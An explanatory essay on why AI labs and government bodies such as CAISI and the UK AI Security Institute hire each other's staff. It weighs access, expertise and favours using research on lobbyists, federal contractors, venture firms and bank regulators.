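# Whether connections or expertise drive staff moves between AI labs and government

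## Who moves between AI labs and government, and what they might be hired for

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the firms it regulates or buys from. In AI, it links a few companies with the public offices that write AI policy, test new models and buy them. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025, then joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026 to run a new policy team. Collin Burns moved the other way. He was a researcher at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic before becoming head of the US government's AI testing centre in April 2026. The Trump administration pushed him out after four days over his Anthropic ties, as Straight Arrow News reported in *Third AI leader out in a year*.

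*Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*, a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm, gives two reasons an employer might hire people who make these moves: their knowledge of policy and procedure, and their relationships with former colleagues. Critics of the revolving door add a third possible reason, that the job is a reward for help given while in office. The three explanations call for different rules, but they are hard to tell apart.

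### The labs and the bodies that test their models

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They need more from government than light regulation, because they also sell to it and a dispute with it can be expensive. After Anthropic declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

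The office Burns briefly led, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It has since been renamed again, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI here means the office under any of these names. CAISI's staff evaluate whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They do this through voluntary agreements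 with developers, and NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. When ministers founded it as the AI Safety Institute, they argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments had to develop their own technical expertise. Much of the institute's expertise came from the labs. According to its website, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model for safety testing.

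The usual worry about people moving between AI labs and government is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The term doesn't quite fit CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements and whose official duties include acting as industry's main point of contact in government and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Staff who help an American AI company may just be doing their job. A better test of capture would be whether they soften or withhold a finding about a dangerous capability because a developer would dislike it.

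### Three explanations for a hire

Access value is the part of a hire's value that comes from having former colleagues who trust them and will take their calls. Suppose a lab is drafting a proposal for federal legislation and wants to know how the White House will react. A former White House adviser can call an old colleague and get a frank answer the same afternoon, while a stranger would get a polite, guarded reply. Access can help the government too. Because CAISI tests models by agreement, a director whom the labs' engineers already trust might get models earlier and more candid answers about them.

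Access can also be a liability. Within two weeks of Ball's start at OpenAI, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called him a "village idiot" (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026).

Knowledge value is what a hire is worth for what they know, even if they never contact a former colleague. For a testing body, this knowledge is mostly technical. CAISI has advertised for AI experts, as federal employees or guest researchers, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and someone who has trained frontier models knows where to look for capabilities that a developer's own tests missed. People leaving government know how an executive order gets drafted, which objections the lawyers will raise, and what evidence an evaluator finds persuasive. Knowing which official decides a question also counts as knowledge, while being able to get that official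 to take a call counts as access.

Hiring someone for their knowledge is often innocent. But a lab might also hire a former government tester because they can tell it which weaknesses the official tests miss, and the public would much rather it didn't.

The favour hypothesis, which economists call quid pro quo, is the view that a job is a reward for lenient or helpful decisions made in office. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a testing body writes a mild report on a model's hacking abilities, and a year later the developer offers the evaluator a well-paid post. This can work without a bargain, as long as officials notice who gets hired afterwards and conclude that favourable decisions lead to job offers.

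In real cases, it can be hard to tell a favour from plain agreement. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks such moves, notes in its profile *Dean Ball* that Ball has repeatedly supported federal preemption of state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. That could look like a favour to OpenAI, but the same profile gives a reason to take agreement seriously. Ball strongly opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI also fought and that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, before Ball worked in the White House. If an employer recruits people who already share its views, its hires will look suspicious whether or not anyone did it a favour.

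### Why a salary cannot settle the question

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps here. Write what an employer pays as

pay = K + A + R

where K is the value of the hire's knowledge, A is the value of their access, and R is any reward for past favours. K and A are payments for work still to come, and R is a payment for something already done.

Outsiders see at most the total salary, which isn't enough to work out the size of its three parts. A salary of $500,000 could be nearly all for knowledge or nearly all for contacts. Even a surprisingly large salary doesn't help much, because frontier labs pay skilled people very well whether or not they have worked for a government.

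A person's career is not much better evidence of why they were hired. Someone who spent four years writing AI policy learned how policy gets made, befriended the other people making it, and had chances to help a future employer. All three probably increase with seniority, so any of them could explain a finding that senior officials earn more after leaving.

The equation also simplifies by treating its terms as separate when they can affect each other. For example, officials may take a former colleague's calls because that colleague knows the subject. It also assumes that pay reflects what the hire is worth to the employer, which is a poor assumption for people entering government. Ball said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the CAISI post, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). A government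 salary reveals very little about what such a recruit is worth to a testing body. For recruits from industry, R also needs a different reading, since the concern is that an official will go easy on an old employer out of loyalty, because of shares they still hold, or in the hope of going back.

### What a ban removes

Governments mostly respond to the revolving door with cooling-off periods, which prohibit certain contacts, tasks or employers for a fixed time after someone leaves a job. The two main kinds are contact bans, which stop people from approaching their former agency but let them work for a firm and advise it privately, and employment bans, which stop them from working for the firm or taking its pay.

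In the equation, a contact ban removes A and leaves K, while an employment ban removes both until it expires. Suppose three hires are each worth $500,000 to an employer in their first year after leaving government. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars and assume the ban lasts that whole year.

| Main reason for the hire | K | A | R | Pay with no ban | Pay under a contact ban | Pay under an employment ban |
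|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Expertise | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| A past favour | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 400 | 0 |

If employers mainly want contacts, a contact ban removes most of a hire's value to them, so there is little reason to ban employment as well. If they mainly want expertise, a contact ban changes very little, and an employment ban would keep a useful person idle for a year. That loss is probably large in AI, where a year-old understanding of the best models is already out of date.

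A contact ban does not change the value of an expert or of someone owed a favour. Changes in pay or hiring when a government introduces such a ban can therefore give an estimate of A, but they do not separate K from R. Estimating R requires looking at what officials did while they were still in office. An employment ban may not stop a reward either, because a firm can wait until the year is up and give it then.

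US federal law relies mainly on contact bans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law's post-employment rules focus on former officials who represent someone before the government. One of these rules, Section 207(c), restricts former senior officials from approaching their old department or agency for one year. A ban this narrow doesn't remove all the value of a former official's connections, since the official may still have friends elsewhere in government.

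Overly strict rules can also make it harder for the government to attract and keep able people, as a Senate committee warned in 1977. A machine-learning researcher deciding whether to spend two years at CAISI will take into account that strict rules would keep them out of work for a third year.

### The employer's motive and the mover's motive

K, A and R all describe what the employer is paying for, but the person who moves may have different reasons. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that labs would make some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and that he had to "go inside" one to develop his ideas further. He also wrote that OpenAI approached him, and that he would have refused the job without the freedom to publish his own opinions.

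Even if all of that is true, it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted from Ball. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, praised Ball's thinking about risk and governance, which suggests the company wanted his knowledge. The reporter wrote in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that the company had gained "someone who knows government", which could equally mean knowledge or access. Public statements are weak evidence in any case, because companies don't announce that they hired someone for their contacts.

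A mover's sincerity is therefore no argument against access value, since an idealist can have excellent contacts. Similarly, someone who changes jobs purely for money can have expertise that justifies their salary. Favours are different because the official's expectations matter. A reward that nobody expected might be distasteful, but it cannot have changed any decision. The favour hypothesis therefore threatens the public interest only if officials expect to be rewarded later for friendly decisions.

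### Two ways to measure what a connection is worth

Researchers can't separate the three terms from a single case, so they look for moments when one changes and the others stay the same. They mostly use two methods.

An event study compares the same person, firm or agency before and after a change. In finance, it often tracks a company's share price in the days around an announcement, such as the news that a former official is joining the board. A jump in the price is an estimate of what investors think the hire is worth to the company beyond the cost of paying them, but it combines the value of the hire's knowledge with the value of their access. To isolate access, researchers need an event that removes the hire's contact without changing what the hire knows, such as their old boss leaving office. If the amount clients or employers will pay then drops suddenly, that suggests they were paying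 for access.

The weakness of comparing pay before and after a rule change is that other things happen at the same time. Suppose an agency introduces a one-year contact ban, and the average first-year pay of people leaving the agency falls from $300,000 to $240,000. The ban may have caused the drop, or the whole industry may have had a bad year.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing that change with the change in a group that the event did not affect. If a similar agency had no new ban, and pay for people leaving it fell from $280,000 to $260,000, then $20,000 of the drop probably had nothing to do with the rule:

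effect of the ban = (240,000 − 300,000) − (260,000 − 280,000) = −40,000

The estimate is a loss of $40,000, which is a rough measure of the access that the ban took away.

The comparison is valid only if pay at the two agencies would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers usually check whether it did so in earlier years, which offers some reassurance but can't prove that it would have continued to do so after the ban began. The comparison can also mislead if officials with the best contacts rush to leave before the ban starts, because those who leave afterwards are then a different group. Or firms may hire from the second agency instead and push up pay there. If that added $10,000 to the second agency's figure, pay there would otherwise have fallen by $30,000, and the ban's true effect was only $30,000.

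Both methods work best with many similar moves and a clean change in the rules, and AI offers neither yet. CAISI is three years old and has had several directors and names. UK AISI would make a poor comparison group because it recruits under different rules and has a bigger budget. The data are thin even for the US government as a whole. The Congressional Research Service noted that most research had followed former members of Congress and their staff, especially those who became lobbyists, whose work depends on contacts. In its own data on political appointees under Presidents Bush and Obama, only 8% had registered as lobbyists before or after their time in government. The share was highest at the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, at 18%. Studies of lobbyists may therefore exaggerate how much access matters for everyone else, though a former official who quietly advises a company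 on whom to call and what to say would not appear in a lobbying register.

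## The case that employers pay for connections

Hirsch, Kang and colleagues argue in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* that politicians lack time more than expertise and can't investigate every request. If a senator's office gets a dozen pleas for tariff relief in a week and has time to look into two, being one of those two is worth money, whoever wrote the technical argument. A lobbyist with access can therefore earn a good living by putting other people's expertise in front of officials who will read it.

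Busy people also need to know whom to believe. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, quote the Republican congressman John Boehner as saying in 2006 that without "personal, long-standing relationships" members of Congress could not tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones. They also cite an insider who named "contacts, contacts, contacts" as the three important things about lobbying.

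Lobbyists often reject this account, saying clients pay them for understanding policy and the inner workings of government. To test that claim, researchers needed to find people who had lost their contacts but kept their knowledge.

### When the senator leaves office

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied congressional staff who had become lobbyists. It examined what happened to a lobbyist's revenue when the senator they had once worked for retired, died or lost an election.

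The data exist because the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes lobbyists report what their clients pay. According to LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, the team tracked the revenue of every federal lobbyist and matched those who were former congressional staff to the senators and representatives they had worked for. Bertrand and colleagues, who later used the team's data, count 1,354 such pairs.

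Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists*, a 2010 column, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and reports that it was immediate and lasted at least three years. These figures imply that the typical lobbyist had been bringing in about $740,000 a year. This is what clients paid for the lobbyist's work, and the lobbyist's own salary may have been much less. The column also describes a half-yearly chart in which revenue drops by around 50% just after a senator's exit and recovers only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 24%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

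In the earlier equation, A falls when the senator leaves, but K does not change, because a lobbyist who understood Medicare payment rules the day before still understands them. R should not change either, because a client who was repaying an old favour would have no reason to stop when the senator retires. The exception is a client who hired the former aide to please the senator. That client would leave too, and the test would wrongly count the lost money as access.

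The researchers found that lobbyists' revenue dropped sharply when the senator left office. If weak staff had ended up working for weak politicians, and both the lobbyist's business and the senator's career had been declining for years, revenue would have fallen gradually before the exit. According to the passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue also dropped in a small group of unexpected exits, which suggests that lobbyists weren't just winding down their practices ahead of a planned retirement.

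Former staff also lost more when a senator left than when a representative did, and within each chamber they lost more when the departing member was long-serving or had better committee posts. The loss was larger still when the member sat on one of the "money committees", such as Senate Finance or House Ways and Means. One would expect this if clients were paying to reach people with power.

Connections lose value when the contact leaves office. Draca (2012) argues in *The revolving door* that this gives an aide with a powerful boss a reason to leave early and sell the connection while the boss is still in office. Congress might then attract people who are good at building relationships but have no great interest in policy. Draca acknowledges that the study has no direct evidence that clients benefited from these connections, only that they were willing to pay for them.

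### Knowing the senator and being known by the senator

General expertise survives a senator's retirement, but some knowledge does not. A former aide knows which arguments move the senator, which factory back home the senator worries about, and which member of staff really drafts the amendments. All of this is knowledge by the definition used so far, because the aide could write it down and hand it to a stranger. It also becomes worthless on the same day as the friendship. What the departing-patron test measures is therefore

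fall in revenue = access to that senator + knowledge of that senator

and the $177,000 is a ceiling on the first term. If a third of it was really payment for knowing the senator's mind, access to the senator was worth $118,000.

The finding that ties to powerful senators are worth more doesn't show whether employers pay for connections or expertise, since knowing how a committee chair thinks is also more valuable than knowing how a newcomer thinks. Bertrand and colleagues leave the question open, suggesting that connected lobbyists may be valuable for their deep knowledge of a politician's constituency, for a relationship of trust, or for both.

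Moves in the opposite direction, from lobbying into government, give this case a little support. In *Lobbyists into Government*, Egerod and McCrain (2023) studied what happens to a lobbying firm when one of its lobbyists takes a government job. They identified 815 such lobbyists from 412 firms between 2001 and 2020. Their main analysis used 142 of these moves, comparing each firm with others that had the same history of connections but had not just gained one. Revenue rose by about 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year. The number of clients barely changed, and the extra money came from existing clients, who each paid about a third more.

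The firm's clients pay it more just after it has lost an employee and everything that employee knew about policy, which general expertise can't explain. But the remaining staff know how their old colleague thinks, much as an aide knows a senator, so it is less ambiguous, but still not certain, whether clients are paying for connections or expertise. The gain was clear for the first two half-years, but later estimates were smaller and mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

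A contact ban would properly separate the value of contact from the value of knowing what a senator wants to hear, because a former aide who may not phone the senator can still share that knowledge with a colleague. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff cluster just below the salary at which a one-year contact ban begins, which hints that contact has a value of its own.

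The 24% figure can also understate the value of connections. A lobbyist whose old boss retires still has friends in other offices, and clients keep paying for those connections. The figure measures only the revenue tied to one relationship, so it doesn't show that the other 76% comes from expertise.

### Lobbyists who change subject to follow a politician

Bertrand and colleagues studied the whole lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They needed a measure of connection that also covered lobbyists who had never been on a politician's staff, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, too little to buy much, so they treated it as a sign of an existing relationship.

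Their main test for connections is whether lobbyists change issues when a politician they know changes committees. If a member of the health committee moves to defence, a health care lobbyist connected to that member should also take up defence if they rely on contacts, but should stay with health and find someone new to talk to if they rely on expertise.

When politicians switched committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to new issues. Across all possible pairs of a lobbyist and a politician who had switched, the two took up an average of 0.16 new issues in common. The overlap was between 17% and 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on how strictly the researchers controlled for differences between individual lobbyists and politicians. They also accounted for lobbyists who already worked on the politician's new subject. Lobbyists followed politicians only when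 the two belonged to the same party, and the tendency was stronger among lobbyists who did not specialise.

It's hard to see why a client would want a health lobbyist's views on fighter jets, so this is good evidence that contacts shape what lobbyists do. The earlier problem remains, though, because a lobbyist who knows how a politician thinks can use that knowledge on any committee.

### Experts whom the other party will hear

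The same paper also contains the best evidence in this literature that expertise matters. Bertrand and colleagues called a lobbyist a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue in every active year. About one lobbyist in four qualified.

Among the lobbyists connected to each politician, about 17% of non-specialists came from the other party, compared with roughly 26% of specialists, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap was about 15 points for Democratic politicians and 5 for Republicans.

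The test is based on the theory of biased advice. A politician who hears only from friendly lobbyists will hear the same exaggerations from all of them. An adviser with the opposite bias makes it harder for either side to exaggerate, so the politician learns more. A politician looking for information should therefore be more willing to cross party lines for an expert than for a fixer. One who is trading favours has no obvious reason to make that distinction.

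Politicians seem to listen to specialists from the opposite party, though the evidence is indirect because the researchers observed donations, not conversations. These specialists made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59.1%.

### What clients pay extra for

Bertrand and colleagues had no data on lobbyists' incomes, so they used lobbying reports, which show what a client paid and which lobbyists did the work. They compared about 190,000 reports from outside lobbying firms, adjusting for the issues covered, the year and the size of the team. Clients paid 3 to 5% more if the team included a specialist in one of the report's issues, and 8 to 10% more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician who dealt with one of those issues.

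The connection added about $5,100 to $6,300 to the average report, which was worth $63,200. A lobbyist typically works on at least 23 reports a year, so the researchers estimate that being connected is worth more than $116,000 annually. This is roughly comparable to the $177,000 from the departing-patron test, although the two studies define a connection quite differently.

The premium for expertise disappeared in estimates of how much each individual lobbyist added to the price of a report. These estimates were possible for 3,926 lobbyists who had been active for at least six years and had worked in changing teams. Specialists added no more than other lobbyists, and people who concentrated on few issues added less. Lobbyists with at least five political connections added 6 to 10% more than those with fewer, and past experience in the White House added another 12 to 15%.

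Lobbyists' earnings also varied with political power. Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when their party controlled Washington, and the gap peaked in the first year of George W. Bush's second term. By contrast, when spending on an issue rose, more lobbyists began working on it, most of them non-specialists, and the specialists' average revenue did not change.

Bertrand and colleagues conclude that connections are scarcer than expertise. A newcomer can learn an issue quickly, or the client can bring in an expert from industry or a university, but nobody can quickly build a long friendship with a committee chair. They also conclude that neither connections nor expertise is a sufficient explanation on its own. The 2011 working-paper version of *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* called connections "central to what lobbyists do". The published paper gives expertise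 more credit and claims only a "more consistent" premium for connections.

Even that claim depends on how accurately expertise and connections were measured. A lobbyist can work on one subject without understanding it, while one with a doctorate in pharmacology and varied clients would not count as a specialist. Errors like this tend to make a premium look smaller than it is. But donations, the measure of connections, also miss many real ties. Of 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to that relative, and donations identified only 40.5% of the pairs of former aide and boss in the Blanes i Vidal data. Both estimated premiums are probably too low, and it isn't clear which is further off.

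Hirsch and colleagues offer another explanation for the connection premium. They argue that politicians trust lobbyists who turn some clients away, so a lobbyist who represents anyone with money will soon lose access. Lobbyists who share a politician's views find it easier to be selective about clients. They tested this on lobbyists for foreign governments and other foreign interests, who must by law report individual contacts. These lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians close to them in ideology, and charged more for doing so, but brought those politicians fewer clients. If this is right, clients still pay for access, but a past job in a senator's office may partly be a proxy for shared beliefs.

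### Friends among the staff

A senator's departure removes one very important contact, but much of the work in Congress goes through staff. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain counted how many of each lobbyist's former congressional office colleagues still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job. An increase from the average of 70 such colleagues to 128 was associated with $155,000 more revenue that year, or about $2,700 per additional colleague. For lobbyists with certain backgrounds, the increase was $360,000.

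In the published version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), McCrain concludes that ties to former co-workers are the main reason these lobbyists are worth more than others. This is weaker evidence than the departing-patron test because McCrain compares different people, and someone with 128 surviving ties has probably worked in more offices, or bigger ones, and learned more. The analysis controls for job title and chamber, but that removes only part of the difference. Counting only former colleagues who are still congressional staff helps separate connections from expertise, because lobbyists keep what they learned in an old job even after their colleagues leave.

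The result also helps to explain why lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose only 24% of their revenue when that senator leaves office. They may still know dozens of other people in Congress.

### From Congress to AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lobbyists for hire who deal with a legislature. The AI labs' best-known recruits from government are employees, and much of their business is with the White House, the Pentagon and testing bodies such as CAISI.

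The case for access is weaker when a lab hires a former official directly, because an employee can't choose clients. If lobbyists earn trust by turning people away, as Hirsch and colleagues argue, a former official who works for one lab has less of it to offer, since everyone knows whose request is coming. The official can still refuse to pass on the lab's worst ideas, and Ball's insistence on publishing independent opinions may protect some credibility. The pay figures in Bertrand and colleagues exclude in-house lobbyists. Those lobbyists were less than half as likely as outside ones to have made any campaign donation, and many observers think they mainly watch for trouble and call in a lobbying firm when they find it. A lab could do the same, paying a firm for its contacts and hiring its own staff for what they know.

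A connection is probably also worth less at an agency, though the evidence is thinner. Egerod and McCrain found that a lobbyist's move to a congressional office raised the old firm's revenue by about 40%, against about 20% for a move to an executive agency. The agency figure rests on 48 moves and is imprecise. They suggest that one friend inside an agency is worth less because an agency is much larger than a congressional office. But for 35 lobbyists whom the Trump administration appointed in early 2017, they found a gain of around 36%, close to the result for Congress. That period was unusual because few firms had expected the administration and many clients were anxious to know what it would do. AI companies in 2026 may be in a similar position.

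*Foot out the door* notes that agency officials also tend to have longer careers and more specialised experience than congressional staff. Long careers give them more knowledge to sell, and also mean that the colleagues they leave behind stay at the agency, so their contacts remain useful. CAISI has so far been an exception. It has had several directors in three years, and one of them, Burns, served for only four days, so a lab that had hired someone for their friendship with Burns would have lost its link to the director within a week.

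The best reason to think access matters more in AI policy than in Congress is that so few people decide AI policy. A lobbyist with twenty equally useful contacts loses 5% of their combined value when one leaves, while a lobbyist with four loses a quarter. A few White House advisers and agency heads settle most AI questions, so a single friendship can cover a large part of what a lab needs. CAISI's reliance on voluntary agreements makes access matter even more, because it and the labs have to work out informally much of what a statute would otherwise fix. But bad relationships also do more harm in a small field. Ball's quarrel with a senior Pentagon official would matter less if there were fifty other officials to talk to.

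Expertise is also harder to replace in AI than in most lobbying. Bertrand and colleagues attributed the low price of expertise in lobbying to how easily newcomers could take up an issue or bring in an expert. Very few people have trained a frontier model, and a lobbyist can't quickly learn to do it. But the labs already employ most of those people, so a lab that hires a former White House adviser lacks an understanding of government and someone whom officials will call back, rather than machine-learning knowledge. The lobbying studies are a fair guide to that kind of hire, with the caveats above. They are a poor guide to why CAISI or UK AISI would recruit a researcher from a lab, because a testing body needs the technical knowledge that labs have and governments mostly don't.

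## The case that employers pay for expertise

On the knowledge view, companies hire former officials because dealing with a government is hard. Emery and Faccio (2025) report in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that federal regulations between 2000 and 2018 contained an average of about 70,000 phrases that imposed a duty or prohibition on makers of pesticides and fertilisers. Someone who helped write or enforce those rules is useful to a company that must follow them, even if none of that person's former colleagues will talk to them.

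Companies seem to consider regulation when they hire. When an agency's rules for an industry grew by one standard deviation, firms appointed between 10% and 29% more of the agency's former staff to top positions the following year. The 10% figure comes from the strictest comparison, which controls for anything that affected all the industries under an agency at once, and it is only weakly statistically significant.

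### Technical, procedural and inside knowledge

Former officials can sell several kinds of knowledge, and a company that lacks one may have plenty of another. Technical knowledge means understanding the subject itself, such as how a jet engine works or how to train an AI model. Procedural knowledge means understanding how government works, including how an agency scores bids and which types of contract allow a price rise. Inside knowledge is non-public information about a particular decision, such as a rival's bid or a rule an agency has drafted but not announced.

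People in the business don't always distinguish technical expertise from procedural knowledge. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises government contractors, lists technical expertise among the attractions of departing federal employees, but its examples are acquisition, programme management and policy development, which are mostly procedural knowledge.

Inside knowledge is the most troubling of the three. According to an Air Force memorandum described by the watchdog group POGO, a former Air Force IT official joined the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton in 2011 and arrived on his first day with a hard drive of non-public information about bids and contractor selection. The Air Force proposed barring the firm's San Antonio office from government contracts. US law forbids people to pass on such information, but it's much harder to police what a former official remembers, such as which option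 an agency favored.

### Contracts before and after a hire

The broadest evidence on whether employers pay for expertise comes from government contracts. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018, looking for earlier jobs at 187 federal executive agencies. In an average year, just over half of the firms had at least one former agency employee in a top position, and about 18% had someone who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. The median gap between leaving an agency and joining the firm was about five weeks for this group and 14 years for people who joined later.

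Firms that hire former officials differ from firms that don't, so a simple comparison of their contracts would mean little. Emery and Faccio instead used a separate observation for every combination of firm, agency and year, more than 4.4 million in all. Their model has this form:

Y(i,a,t) = α(e) + firm–agency effect + agency–industry–year effect + firm–year effect + error

Y is 1 if agency a signs a contract with firm i in year t, and 0 otherwise. The term α(e) is the extra chance of a contract e years after the hire, compared with three or more years before it. The other effects, known as fixed effects, remove rival explanations.

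Suppose a drone maker hires an Air Force official in 2012 and wins an Air Force contract in 2013. The firm–agency effect controls for lasting reasons the company sells to the Air Force, such as having a factory next to a base. The agency–industry–year effect controls for the Air Force buying drones from everybody in 2013, and the firm–year effect controls for the company doing well with all its customers that year. The estimate can still be wrong if something else changes for that firm and that agency alone, such as the company finishing a drone that only the Air Force wants.

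The table gives the estimated change in the chance of a contract, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

| Time relative to the hire | Joined within two years of leaving the agency | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +0.3 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +0.1 |
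| Two years after | +2.4* | −0.6 |
| Three or more years after | +2.0* | −0.8 |

The increases after firms hired people who had recently left government are small in absolute terms because most agencies buy nothing from most firms. The average chance of a contract between a given firm and agency was only 2.75% a year, so the relative increase was 74.3% to 87.1%. Firms saw no increase after hiring people who had left government longer ago.

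Emery and Faccio interpret this as support for what they call the knowledge hypothesis, but they count personal connections as knowledge. In terms of the earlier equation, they are testing K + A against R. A firm that is repaying a favour has already benefited by the time it hires the official, while it benefits from knowledge and access only after the hire. Their result therefore counts against the favour hypothesis more than against the value of access.

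The lack of any gain from later hires is also consistent with both the knowledge and access explanations, because after 14 years the rules have changed and many of the old colleagues have retired. The later hires had also spent less time at their agencies, and "captain" and "military service" were among their most common former positions, so many may never have known much about procurement.

Firms did not become significantly less likely to win contracts after a former official left. This is slight evidence that expertise matters more than access, because colleagues can keep using procedures they learned from the official, while the official's contacts leave with them. The result is also consistent with the hire never having made much difference.

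The rise of 2.1 points, or 75%, in the year before the hire is a problem for the expertise explanation, because officials doing favours for a future employer would produce the same pattern. Emery and Faccio looked for such a rise among presidential appointees who changed jobs in the year after an election, because these officials had power and many could expect to be replaced. They found no significant rise in contracts before these moves. This is weak evidence against favours, because the standard errors were roughly six to nine percentage points and the rise they were looking for was about two. Better evidence comes from a comparison with similar firms in the same industry, in which the rise before the hire shrank to 1.4 points and was no longer significant, while the gains in the two years after the hire were slightly larger than in the main analysis.

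The early rise is also a problem for the knowledge view. If an expert wins contracts for a firm, business should pick up only after the expert arrives, but these firms were doing almost as well the year before. Emery and Faccio suggest that firms recruit from an agency when they expect to do more business with it and need someone to manage the contracts. Such a firm would still be paying for expertise or access, but the 74 to 87% increase would be a poor measure of how much business the hire brought in.

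### Raising the price after winning

A firm that wins a government contract can try to renegotiate the price if its costs turn out higher than expected. Emery and Faccio explain in an article about their research that this tempts firms to bid low and ask for more later, and that someone who knows the agency's procedures and decision-makers would help them do so.

Firms with someone in a top position who had recently left government negotiated a higher price on an estimated 2.10% of their contracts, compared with 0.86% for firms without one. Their price increases were also larger, averaging 238% of the contract's original value instead of 188%. The difference appeared in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for straightforward purchases, but was not clear in the cost-plus contracts they use for complicated ones. This makes it hard to argue that firms had simply hired experts to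 handle difficult work.

Emery and Faccio calculate the extra cost to the government as a share of the contracts' original value:

(2.10% × 238%) − (0.86% × 188%) ≈ 3.38%

Firms with recent leavers signed contracts worth $813 billion over the period, so the extra cost comes to about $27.5 billion. This is a rough figure because it treats all contracts alike, even though firms renegotiated large contracts more often but by much smaller percentages.

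A firm can therefore profit from expertise at the public's expense without anyone doing it a favour. But these figures could reflect either expertise, such as knowing which clause permits a price rise, or connections, such as knowing the officer who approves it.

### Startups that waited for a ban to end

A recent study, *From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025), separates connections from expertise. It followed more than 400 former US officials who joined venture capital firms, which invest in young companies and often put their own people on those companies' boards. For a year, many of them could not represent anyone before their old unit, but they could contact other parts of the government straight away.

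Startups connected to a former official began winning awards from parts of government outside the official's old unit during the first year. They won almost none from the old unit until the ban ended. Procurement works in much the same way throughout a department, so knowledge alone should have helped them win awards from the old unit just as early. The delay suggests that access mattered there, but the awards from elsewhere suggest that former officials are valuable even when they cannot use their most useful contacts.

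Neither inference is conclusive. Officials have friends in neighbouring offices, so some of the early awards may also reflect access. A cautious startup might wait until the ban ended to bid to the old unit, even if nobody there would have favoured it.

Startups with a former official as lead partner or director received about $1 million more in federal awards over five years, when the average startup in the sample received $0.26 million. This difference could arise because good officials join good investors. To account for that, Eliet-Doillet used the 2019 government shutdown, which affected some agencies more than others and increased the supply of officials looking for private jobs.

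Nearly all the benefit went to startups that the venture firm backed after the official arrived, while companies it already owned a stake in gained little. The officials seem to have helped mainly by spotting companies that the government would want to fund, which takes judgement about technology and what agencies need. An official who was mainly making introductions could have made them for the companies the firm already backed too. Few of these recruits had only a government background, and most had also worked on deals or on technology close to the startup's own.

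### Banks that hired from their regulators

Firms want more from government than contracts. A bank mostly wants to avoid trouble with its supervisors, and it could hire a former supervisor either to learn what supervisors look for or to persuade them to look less closely. Shive and Forster (2017) tried to distinguish these motives in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* by checking whether financial firms became safer or riskier after such a hire.

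Between 2001 and 2015, a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such an appointment, and by 0.8% if the recruit joined as a director or one of the top three executives. There was no average gain when firms announced other changes among their top three executives. For a bank worth $10 billion, a 0.6% rise is $60 million. However, it is impossible to tell from share prices which of the recruit's qualities investors valued.

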